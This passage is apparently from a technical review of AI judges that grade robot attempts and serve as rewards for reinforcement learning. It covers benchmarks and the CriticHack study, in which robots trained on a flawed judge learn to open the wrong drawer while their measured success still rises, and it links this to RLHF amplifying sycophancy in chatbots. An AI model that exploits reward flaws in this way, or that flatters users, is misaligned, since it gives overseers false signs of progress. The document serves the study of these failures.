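Some false positives may even help, because a robot that gets a small reward for bringing the nut close to the peg is more likely to discover how to finish. Huang and colleagues accept that rewarding partly correct attempts can help exploration, and that false positives may do less harm in tasks easier than the very difficult ones they used. But they argue that partial success must earn only a low reward, which a yes-or-no judge can't give.

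### Results in simulation and on a real robot

Gumbsch and colleagues compared Demo2Reward with other judges on four simulated tasks: the round nut, the stick, closing a box, and pushing a mug under a coffee machine. They did ten training runs per judge. They trained the policies by imitation learning from demonstrations, then with RL. Even with ground-truth rewards, success peaked at about 60% to 80%.

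Demo2Reward produced better policies than every other judge in the comparison, with success rates up to 40 percentage points higher. On the mug task, its policies did nearly as well as those trained with the ground-truth reward. Most of the other judges barely worked, and RoboReward 8B, which had been used to train a real arm to open a drawer, produced no useful policies. Converting its five grades to yes-or-no judgments didn't help on the two tasks where the researchers tried it. They suggest that RoboReward may not transfer well to simulated images because it was trained mostly on data from real robots.

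The researchers also tried simpler ways of improving the unmodified judge on two tasks. A larger VLM was no better, and asking the VLM to explain its verdict made the policies worse. Showing it a successful demonstration alongside each attempt also made them worse, even though demonstrations helped when the search used them to write a better instruction. The researchers suspect that longer inputs make the judgement harder for the VLM.

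In the real-world test, a Franka arm started with a lid in its gripper and had to put it on a pot. The search used ten demonstrations, and the judge gave one verdict after each 30-step attempt. After about 100 attempts, policies trained with the rewritten instruction succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than those trained with the original. They did about as well as policies trained with the ground-truth reward.

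This is encouraging, but it comes from one short task and three training runs per reward. The ground-truth reward was also crude. It checked only whether the gripper came within about 3 centimetres of the right position, whereas the rewritten instruction requires the lid to rest on the pot without being held. An attempt that left the lid tilted could pass the position check even though it had failed. In an earlier version of the paper, Gumbsch and colleagues attributed the unmodified judge's weaker results to frequent false positives. They dropped that explanation from the published version, and neither version gives the judge's error rates on this task.

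### Instructions that misdescribe the scene

Many of the rewritten instructions are sensible checklists that describe what the objects look like, specify where they should end up and list details to ignore. Others describe the scene incorrectly. For example, the instruction for the stick task calls the blue stick red. Gumbsch and colleagues think such descriptions produce better verdicts than correct ones would because they match how the VLM perceives the image.

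One of the instructions for closing the box requires the gripper to have lifted the box off the table, with a green dot visible on top, and never mentions the lid. Read literally, it would reward a robot for picking up an open box. Yet policies trained with it reached a similar success rate to those trained with two other instructions for the same task. The VLM may have misidentified the lid in the gripper as the box.

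The search keeps whatever wording works on the clips, so a person can't tell whether an instruction is safe just by reading it. A wording that depends on a quirk of the VLM may stop working if someone changes the lighting or replaces the VLM. Several instructions mention the green dot, which is probably the simulator's marker for the target position. A real kitchen has no such marker, so an instruction that relies on it would be useless there.

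### What successful demonstrations leave out

The 0% false-positive rate was measured on the same clips that the search used to choose the instruction. With ten searches of 100 rounds each, it could try about 1,000 wordings and keep the one that worked best on those clips. The clips are also far from independent, because hundreds of them come from only three recordings and neighbouring clips are almost identical. The rate on new attempts is probably higher. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction could fit the demonstrations too closely and fail if visual conditions change before training. They suggest using several camera angles or keeping the new instruction close to the original.

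A more basic limit is that every unfinished clip, like RoboReward's shortened videos, shows the start of a successful attempt. None shows a robot that has dropped the can, knocked over the pot or done the wrong task, so the search can't penalise instructions that accept those failures.

The can task shows how this can go wrong. The original instruction requires the robot to put the can into its corresponding container, but the rewritten one allows any compartment. Every demonstration ends with the can in the right place, so dropping this requirement did not lower the instruction's score in the search. The trained policies' true success rate still rose, so they don't seem to have exploited the omission much, probably because they started by imitating the same demonstrations. A policy that explored more freely could earn full reward by using whichever compartment was easiest to reach. Adding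 labelled recordings of the robot's own failures to the search might restore the missing requirement, but Gumbsch and colleagues did not test this.

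## FailBench: how often judges are right about failures they were not trained on

RoboReward, Robometer and Demo2Reward each test their own judge, mostly on recordings or tasks their developers chose. As an outside check, Navasardyan and colleagues built FailBench from 2,197 attempts by robot arms, taken from 14 public sources (12 with real robots and two simulated), and had 13 judges decide whether each attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Flash, a general VLM from Google, did best, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.50. RoboReward 8B scored 0.62 and Guardian 0.63.

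Even a score of 0.77 would produce poor rewards early in training. If a judge correctly passed 77% of successes and wrongly passed 23% of failures, and the robot succeeded in 5% of its attempts, 85% of the rewards would go to failures.

### Failures that leave traces

About three quarters of FailBench's failures happened naturally, while a policy was acting or a person was steering the robot. In some others, somebody made the mistake on purpose. Navasardyan and colleagues class another 100 as synthetic, meaning they became failures only after the recording, for example through editing or relabelling, as did many of RoboReward's training examples. They list the origin of the remaining 60 as undocumented.

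Manufactured failures can make a judge look more accurate than it is. The method that produces a failure also determines its label, so any trace the method leaves in the images can reveal the label. Guardian, for instance, includes examples with identical start and end images. A judge can learn from these that an unchanged scene means failure, but not what a missed grasp looks like. Natural failures are often less obvious, such as when a peg stops just short of its hole or a gripper closes without touching anything.

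Guardian's results fit this explanation. Two of the sources came from Guardian's developers. On the first, BridgeData V2 recordings with manufactured failures, Guardian's balanced accuracy was 0.85, compared with 0.56 for InternVL3-8B, the model it started from. On the second, recordings of a UR5 arm, Guardian scored 0.74 and InternVL3-8B 0.58. The UR5 failures were natural, so Guardian had learned more than how to spot traces of manufacturing, although both sources show each attempt as start and end images, a format used in Guardian's training. On the other 11 sources, Guardian averaged 0.60 and InternVL3-8B 0.64.

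In the published scores, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 8 points lower on the six real-robot sources with natural failures than on the four with staged or manufactured ones. Guardian averaged about 12 points lower. These gaps are a rough measure of how much harder natural failures are, because the sources also differ in their tasks and cameras, which may explain part of the difference.

The attempts in FailBench are probably still easier to judge than those of a robot in training, because Navasardyan and colleagues left out many borderline attempts, such as those with a RoboReward grade of 4. They also checked about a quarter of the set by hand and replaced any example whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

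### How the 13 judges did

The table gives balanced accuracy. The last column covers one of the real-robot sources, where a person steers an arm through assembly tasks such as inserting and twisting parts on a test board.

| Judge | All sources | Real robots | Simulated | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
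| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B Thinking | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback 8B | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B Thinking | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC 7B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
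| FailSense 3B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Guardian, RoboReward, ViFailback, RoboFAC and FailSense are specialist models trained to judge robot attempts. All five scored below every general VLM except the smallest. The two Hy-Embodied models were trained for robot work but not to detect failures.

The judges ranked in almost the same order on simulated and real attempts, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Their scores varied more on real attempts, with a variance of 0.0135 compared with 0.0089, so a test in simulation can hide differences that matter on a real robot. There were only two simulated sources, though, and a judge's scores on them could differ widely. RoboReward scored 0.73 on the first and 0.48 on the second.

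RoboFAC's score of 0.51 looks incompatible with the 80.6% accuracy that its developers published, but the two figures agree. On the RoboFAC recordings in FailBench, the judge caught all 30 failures and recognised only 2 of 30 successes. The developers' own test set has 960 failures and 244 successes. With the same error rates, accuracy on that set would be

(960 × 1.00 + 244 × 0.067) / 1,204 = 81%.

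A program that always answered "failure" would score 80%.

### Movement is easier to judge than contact

Navasardyan and colleagues read a sample of the errors, mostly from Gemma 4 31B, an open model whose written reasoning they could inspect. The model's accuracy did not seem to depend on the type of robot, or on whether the task was pushing, placing or folding. It usually noticed when the robot moved the wrong object, but it often missed a slipped grasp, a gripper that had closed on nothing, or an object released slightly out of place.

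A camera may record very little of the evidence in these cases. In a picture of the whole workspace, only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully seated, and the gripper may be covering them. No judge scored above 0.60 on the assembly tasks. Since that source has only 124 attempts, a score of 0.60 is compatible with a true value from about 0.51 to 0.69, so even the best judge may have done little better than guessing.

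The distinction between movement and contact is less firmly established than the scores, because the inspection followed no fixed procedure and Navasardyan and colleagues did not label and count the failures by type. Gemma's score of 0.95 on the failures taken from RoboFAC doesn't fit the distinction well, since a third of those failures are grasping errors and the rest are errors of position or angle. A person had made those mistakes on purpose, which may have made them easier to see.

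People can't always tell from video either. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), one person labeled 200 recordings that robot hobbyists and researchers had shared online, and found the outcome unclear in 65. A judge that must answer yes or no has to guess in such cases. Liang, Lin and colleagues argue that judges should decline to answer when no camera shows whether the task succeeded. Force sensors or microphones might settle some of these cases. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, but none of the 13 judges received that data.

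### Doubt resolved as success

Gemma often identified the uncertain detail but still reported success. In one attempt, a toy ended up at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma's reasoning included the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or just at it, but no answer, and the model still reported success. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl was empty in every later frame, but Gemma reported that the apple was clearly visible inside it.

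More cameras didn't always help. In one attempt, some grapes seemed to be in the gripper from one view, but two other views showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and reported success. It also judged a bolt to be inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. These mistakes suggest that the model was judging whether the robot had moved towards the right place, as Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did when it gave full marks for reaching towards a closed drawer.

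Some judges lean towards failure instead. ViFailback and RoboFAC almost always answered "failure". RoboReward also seems to have rejected many real successes, because it shared many of its errors with ViFailback. Of the attempts that at least one of those two got wrong, both got 59% wrong, compared with 14% for RoboReward and Gemini. *TrustRoboReward* shows both sizes of RoboReward giving a 3 to an attempt that deserved a 5. But RoboReward judged all 30 failures in a set of scripted kitchen tasks to be successes, so whether it errs towards success or failure depends on the recordings.

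Gemma's reasoning was longer when its answers were wrong (1,868 characters on average) than when they were right (1,464). Too little reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain its errors on difficult attempts. The extra reasoning didn't necessarily do harm, because harder cases may lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. More text probably doesn't help because it can't supply evidence the model failed to get from the images. If the model has misread the bowl as containing an apple, it can go on reasoning from that mistake.

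Combining judges helped little, even though different judges tended to be wrong about different attempts. A majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best single judge in that comparison. On assembly, the vote scored 0.55.

### Cropping to the part that matters

Changing the input worked somewhat better. Navasardyan and colleagues added a step before the judgement:

1. A VLM receives the instruction and four frames from the attempt, but not the outcome.
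2. It draws a rectangle around the region that should settle whether the robot succeeded.
3. The software crops the video from fixed cameras to that rectangle and leaves moving cameras, such as those on the wrist, uncropped.
4. The judge grades the cropped video with its usual prompt.

With Gemini 3 Flash doing both jobs, average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Accuracy rose by nearly 11 points on one simulated source and 7 on RoboArena, but fell on four other sources. On assembly, accuracy rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

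Cropping seems to help by removing distractions. In a test with Gemma as the judge, blacking out everything outside the rectangle scored 0.784, almost as high as cropping (0.787), up from 0.768 with neither. Enlarging the cropped region to the original frame size scored only 0.774. Cropping can't reveal a contact point that the gripper hides.

### Does training on robot attempts help?

Navasardyan and colleagues also ran the models that the five specialists had started from, using the same prompts and images. All five specialists scored lower on average than their starting models:

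| Specialist | After specialised training | Starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback 8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC 7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense 3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

The differences for Guardian and FailSense are too small to mean much. RoboReward's drop of nearly 6 points is more surprising, because Lee and colleagues found that the same training cut the model's grading error on their benchmark from 0.892 to 0.665. FailBench includes 100 recordings from that benchmark, and RoboReward and its starting model both scored 0.71 on them.

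These results can both be right because Lee and colleagues measured how far each grade was from the correct one, while FailBench measures whether the judge separates successes from failures. A judge that learns to give a failed attempt a 3 instead of a 1 can greatly reduce its grading error without changing any pass-or-fail verdict. Balanced accuracy also depends on the grade required for success. If that grade is 5, a judge that gives every success a 4 and every failure a 2 ranks every success above every failure, but it labels every attempt a failure and has a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

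#### RoboJev on familiar and unfamiliar robots

RoboJev appears to be a success for specialised training. It is an open judge with 27 billion parameters that receives ten frames from the main camera and, where available, the final frame from other cameras. It doesn't write an answer. The software reads the model's raw scores for the words "true" and "false", and turns them into a probability of success:

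p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score for true − score for false) / 0.9)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for "true" gives about 90%. Chen trained RoboJev on 52,598 recordings and tested it on 268 other recordings of the SO-101, a low-cost arm. RoboJev's balanced accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 88.1% for its starting model, JEV-27B-VL, which had no training on robot attempts.

The SO-101 test was similar to RoboJev's training data. RoboJev had trained on 1,388 recordings from the same collection, some made in the same physical setting. Its robot training did not include two of the eight test tasks, unclipping a cable and putting a ring on a peg. Chen also tested the judges on 459 recordings from laboratories and robot setups that were new to RoboJev. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

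| Judge | Images | All SO-101 attempts | Two new SO-101 tasks | Unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 frames and extra final views | 95.2 | 92.5 | 78.2 |
| Its starting model | The same | 88.1 | 91.3 | 79.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 frames | 93.3 | 96.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 frames | 92.8 | 96.3 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 frames | 91.9 | 92.5 | 73.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 frames | 92.5 | 88.8 | 74.4 |
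| Robometer 4B | Whole video | 67.7 | not reported | 59.8 |

Nearly all of RoboJev's advantage over its starting model came from tasks it had trained on. The two new tasks had 80 attempts, evenly split, and RoboJev's lead there was one attempt, or 1.25 points. In the unfamiliar settings, its starting model was slightly ahead. Either difference could be chance. RoboJev's probabilities were also less reliable in the unfamiliar settings. The average gap between its stated probability of success and the real success rate was 15 percentage points, compared with 3 on the SO-101, and it was often too pessimistic.

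Older, smaller versions of RoboJev show the trade-off more clearly. Chen took a trained 4-billion-parameter model and applied only part of the change that training had made to its weights:

| Share of the training change applied | SO-101 | Unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84.0% | 72.6% |
| 50% | 86.8% | 69.0% |
| 75% | 89.3% | 64.1% |
| 100% | 89.1% | 61.4% |

Applying more of the training change improved the judge on the familiar robot, up to a point, but steadily worsened it elsewhere. The 27-billion-parameter version avoided most of this loss, perhaps because its training penalized answers that moved too far from the starting model's on some of the data. A version trained without the penalty ranked attempts less well in unfamiliar settings. Chen trained each version only once and had looked at the test sets during development, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall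 pattern.

RoboJev's 95.2% therefore doesn't contradict FailBench. Specialised training can produce a very good judge for one robot and a known set of tasks, which may be all a laboratory needs. Neither study found that specialised training made a judge better at unfamiliar tasks.

#### Are newer models better?

Chen's comparison includes models newer than any in FailBench. In the unfamiliar settings, the newer general models scored between 74% and 79%, close to Gemini 3 Flash's FailBench average of 0.77. These newer models received only four frames, so they might do better with more. RoboJev's starting model ranked attempts slightly better with ten frames than with four, but Chen had also changed the wording of the prompt, so the extra frames may not explain the improvement.

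On the SO-101, all four newer general models scored above 90%. On FailBench's 300 attempts from the same collection, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 and Gemma 0.78. The newer models may well be better, but the samples also differ. Navasardyan and colleagues used only attempts by π0.5, the most successful policy in the collection. Chen's sample covers seven policies, and a weak policy probably fails in more obvious ways. No judge was tested on both samples, so the effect of the newer models can't be separated from that of the sample.

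### TOPReward and Robometer

Researchers also disagree about whether a judge needs any training on robot attempts. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary VLM without changing its weights. It gives the VLM a video and a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task, then asks whether the statement is true. The basic score is the logarithm of the probability that the next word is "True". Scoring longer and longer parts of the video produces a progress curve.

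To tell successes from failures, they use a more elaborate score:

1. For several lengths of the video, the software calculates log P(True) − log P(False).
2. It subtracts the average of the first three results from the average of the last three, which measures how much the evidence of success grew.
3. It asks directly whether the robot completed the task and calculates log P(Yes) − log P(No) for the whole video.
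4. It rescales the results of steps 2 and 3 to the same average and spread across all the test attempts, then adds them.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure. On 279 attempts, TOPReward reached an AUROC of 0.965 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 0.939 with the 8-billion-parameter version. Robometer's trained success output reached 0.930. The smaller Qwen3-VL's lead over Robometer could easily be due to chance. The larger one's lead is more convincing, but that model has eight times as many parameters as Robometer.

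The rescaling in step 4 uses the whole test set, which a robot would not have when it needs a verdict on one attempt. This probably makes little difference to AUROC, because the rescaling only sets the weights of the two parts. A laboratory could take those weights from earlier recordings, but it would still have to choose a threshold for success, and AUROC doesn't measure how good that choice is. In Chen's test of unfamiliar settings, Robometer ranked attempts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.818, but its balanced accuracy was only 59.8% because the threshold of 0.5 was in the wrong place.

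Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, found TOPReward much weaker. The table shows both teams' results, all using the 8-billion-parameter model for TOPReward.

| Test | Team that ran it | TOPReward | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with progress, ManiRewardBench | TOPReward | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Correlation with progress, Open X-Embodiment | TOPReward | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with time, new robot recordings | Robometer | 0.40 | 0.94 |
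| Ranking attempts at the same task (Kendall's tau) | Robometer | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Separating successes from failures (AUROC) | TOPReward | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The last two rows are hard to compare because the tests behind them differed. Without ties, a tau of 0.13 means the judge ranked about 57% of pairs correctly, while an AUROC of 0.94 means it ranked 94% correctly. But Liang and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, including partial successes, and used only TOPReward's basic score. The AUROC test used the more elaborate score and left out partial successes. Its successes and failures also appear to come from two separate collections that share only six tasks. If so, most of its comparisons were between different tasks, and the result could have been affected by differences in how easily the VLM recognises each task or in how the two collections were filmed.

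The conflict over progress is harder to dismiss, because both teams used the same kind of correlation on successful attempts. Different recordings may explain part of it, but the format of the prompt could explain more. Chat models normally receive a prompt with markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. When Chen, Harrison and colleagues added these markers, the correlation between the 8-billion-parameter model's scores and the order of the frames fell from 0.945 to 0.500, not far from the 0.40 that Liang and colleagues measured. Liang and colleagues describe the prompt as a question instead of a statement, and don't mention whether they used the markers. Testing the model on their recordings with and without the markers would show how much of the difference comes from the format.

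If the format is the cause, TOPReward is a capable judge, but a small change can make it fail. Anyone using it would first have to test the exact prompt and model on labelled attempts. Liang, Lin and colleagues similarly found that a judge's test results depend on how it is queried, and argue that the query should count as part of the judge.

Chen, Harrison and colleagues used TOPReward to give more weight to the useful parts of demonstrations, not as a reward for RL. This improved imitation learning on all six tasks they tried, with 10 trials each. Chen did not train a policy with RoboJev. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) is a rare paper that links a judge's accuracy to the results of RL. It tested an untrained Qwen3-VL and Robometer on about 10,000 attempts from each of four groups of simulated tasks. Both judges did poorly on one group. Policies also gained least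 from RL on that group, which the paper attributes to the judges' errors.

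## CriticHack: a judge that passes its tests and still teaches the wrong behaviour

A laboratory can check that a judge separates successes from failures before using it as a reward, and then check that the robot succeeds more often after training. *CRITICHACK* (Luo et al.) describes a case in which both checks passed even though the robot was learning to open the wrong drawer. The judge, Robometer, had made no such mistake in its developers' own trials with a bowl and a dish rack.

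### The drawer experiment

The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The experiment ran in a physics simulator, which labelled each attempt from the drawers' positions. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. In most of the remaining failures, the robot made little progress on either drawer.

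The starting policy had learned only from demonstrations. RL then adjusted all 252 million parameters of the network that generates its actions, over 40 rounds of 126 attempts. At the end of each attempt, Robometer received eight frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and its estimated probability of success became the reward. Other runs differed only in using a ground-truth reward, which was the distance the middle drawer was open at the end of the attempt, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1.

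Luo and colleagues tested every policy on the same 512 simulated trials. Before RL, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of them and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published reward formula | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

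After training with Robometer, the robot opened the right drawer in about 27% of trials and the wrong one in 25%. Counting only successes would have shown an improvement of 10 points. The 1.6-point increase under the ground-truth reward could be due to chance.

The difference between the two rewards remained after Luo and colleagues added three more runs of each. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 7.4 points in all eight Robometer runs, and by at most 4.1 points in the eight ground-truth runs.

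These counts understate the problem, because an attempt that opens both drawers counts as a success. The share of all attempts in which the robot pulled the upper drawer further open rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 with the ground truth.

The last row of the table uses the formula from Robometer's robot trials, in which the robot loses points at every step until the judge reports success. On a separate set of drawer attempts, the judge reported success in 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the real successes. It also reported success earlier in the failures, at step 236 on average, compared with step 295 in the real successes. Opening the wrong drawer therefore stopped the penalty more often and sooner than opening the right one.

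A second starting policy, which had already had some training on both judges, gave a similar result on a different drawer layout. With Robometer, its success rose by 8.4 points and its wrong-object failures by 3.8. With a ground-truth reward, success rose by 13.3 points and wrong-object failures fell by 1.6, a drop that could be chance. In 2,560 pairs of matched trials from before and after Robometer training, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

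### The same policies on a real arm

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies, with no further training, on a Franka arm in front of a physical copy of the cabinet. They interleaved trials of the different policies in random order and chose the main comparison before the first trial. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, and the trained policies come from three training runs per reward.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
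|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. Each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 for the ground-truth policies. The rise in success from 10.8% to 17.5% could be due to chance.

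All the training took place in simulation, so these trials show that the habit carries over to a real robot, but not that training on real images would produce it. Robometer's scores suggest that it might. On real videos of the starting policy's 120 trials, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.01 for other failures.

### Why the accuracy figure looked good

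On the starting policy's 512 simulated attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, meaning it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the only failures counted were those involving the wrong object, its AUROC was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

The overall figure is a weighted average of two comparisons:

AUROC over all failures = λ × (AUROC against wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures).

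Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The starting policy had 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so λ is 0.17. Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was 0.914, which gives

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

Robots that barely touch a drawer are easy to tell from robots that open one, and these easy cases make up 83% of the weight in the AUROC. Even a judge that scored every wrong-object failure above every success would have reached 0.76, as long as it did equally well on the rest. Something close to this happened with the second starting policy. Robometer's AUROC was 0.813 over all the attempts collected in that study but 0.372 against wrong-object failures, which means that attempts on the wrong drawer usually scored higher than successful ones.

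To test whether Robometer used the drawer's name at all, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 recorded attempts with different instructions. The columns keep the original labels, so a "success" is always an attempt that opened the middle drawer.

| Instruction given to Robometer | Average score of successes | Average score of wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
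| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The scores collapsed when the instruction described another kind of task. But when the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer scored higher than before. RoboReward 8B made the same mistake. When it was told to look for an open top drawer, it gave an average grade of 4.91 to attempts that had opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to attempts that had opened the top one.

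Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but most of those mismatches were probably much easier to spot than mistaking one drawer for another in the same cabinet. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which a robot does the same action to another object in the same scene.

### Which outcomes become more common

Wrong-object failures increased when a robot was trained with Robometer, even though the right drawer scored slightly higher on average than the wrong one. The mathematics of reinforcement learning explains why.

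Many RL methods limit how far a policy can move from its starting point. A standard way to write this is that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy and π is the new one. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's attempts. It is zero if the two policies behave identically and grows as they diverge. A large β therefore means weak optimisation, which keeps the policy close to where it began.

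Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the starting policy produces a particular attempt τ, and r(τ) its reward. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another cannot improve the total. This requires r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) to have the same value for every attempt. Rearranging gives

π(τ) = π₀(τ) × e^(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows with its reward. The new share of an outcome, such as opening the wrong drawer, is its old share times the average factor for that outcome, divided by the average factor for all attempts.

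When β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the new share is approximately

old share × (1 + (average reward of the outcome − average reward of all attempts)/β).

So under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts, even if it scores no higher than success.

The drawer experiment shows how easily this happens. The average reward over all the starting policy's attempts was 0.32. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. Suppose β is 0.5 and each attempt earns exactly the average for its outcome:

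| Outcome | Share before | Reward | Factor e^(r/0.5) | Share × factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 29.7% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47.3% |

The other failures lose a third of their share to the two high-scoring outcomes. The shares measured after training were similar to these, at about 27%, 25% and 48%, although the β of 0.5 is only an illustration.

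Luo and colleagues did this calculation more carefully, using each attempt's score and choosing β to match the rise in reward during training. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The calculation may have fallen short because it can only make existing behaviour more or less common, while real training also creates new behaviour.

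Under this rule, a judge with a perfect AUROC can still make one kind of failure more common. A judge that gave every success 0.9, every wrong-object failure 0.5 and every other failure 0.1 would have an AUROC of 1.0, because it would never rank a failure above a success. But with the shares in the table, the average reward would be 0.29, well below what wrong-object failures receive. With β at 0.5, their share would rise from 14.1% to 16.9%. Stronger optimisation would eventually remove them, and at a β of 0.1 their share would fall to 1.5%, but a laboratory that stopped training early would have a robot that opens the wrong drawer more often than before.

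The same condition appears in research on chatbots. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study why language models agree more with users' false beliefs after training on human preferences. They show that, under weak optimisation, agreement grows if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model gives each kind of answer, so agreement grows very little if that model almost never agrees with false beliefs. By the same reasoning, a robot that never opened the wrong drawer before RL would be much safer with a judge like Robometer, unless it discovered the behaviour by exploring.

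### When success falls

Under strong optimisation, averages matter less and the highest scores take over. The second starting policy shows the danger, because Robometer gave its wrong-object failures an average of 0.70 and its successes only 0.63. Its other failures averaged about 0.13. If each attempt again earned the average for its outcome, the formula would give these shares:

| β | Success | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
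|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0% | 16.6% | 60.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.8% | 29.7% | 34.5% |
| 0.1 | 40.5% | 58.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 25.5% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| 0.02 | 4.0% | 96.0% | 0.0% |

The success rate rises at first because there are plenty of low-scoring failures to replace. Once these are almost gone, wrong-object failures can become more common only by replacing successes. Someone who watched only the success rate would see nothing wrong until late in training.

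Luo and colleagues observed this collapse in separate experiments. They froze the policy and trained a small selector to choose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for it, much as DSRL steers a policy by choosing its noise. In one run on the drawer task, the average score from Robometer rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 in 64 trials and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

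Keeping the policy close to its demonstrations did not stop it from opening the wrong drawer, though this may prevent strange new movements. The frozen policy could already open that drawer, and choosing among 24 noise sequences was enough to make it do so in most trials.

These experiments covered both of the paper's tasks, two RL algorithms and two judges. The judges were Robometer and LIV, an older model that compares the final image with the instruction. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 training runs. The formula could make predictions for 26 combinations of run and object colour. Its predicted changes had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes in wrong-object failures and 0.79 with the measured changes in success. However, the formula requires the rise in reward during training as an input, so it could not have made these predictions before training.

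### Predictions made before training

In a second, stricter test, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The decoy was either blue or almost the same red. Luo and colleagues set up three layouts and predicted the result of each before training.

The starting policy chose a cube mostly by position and little by colour, so if it learned to favour one position, it would stack whichever cube was there. Stacking the wrong cube was therefore a direct alternative to stacking the right one, and the relevant comparison was between their average rewards. Robometer's scores also varied with position. When the decoy was nearly red, stacking either cube scored higher if the cube came from what the researchers call the second position.

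| Position of the right cube | Decoy | Average reward for wrong cube | Average reward for right cube | Predicted effect on wrong stacks | Wrong stacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red and blue, mixed | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

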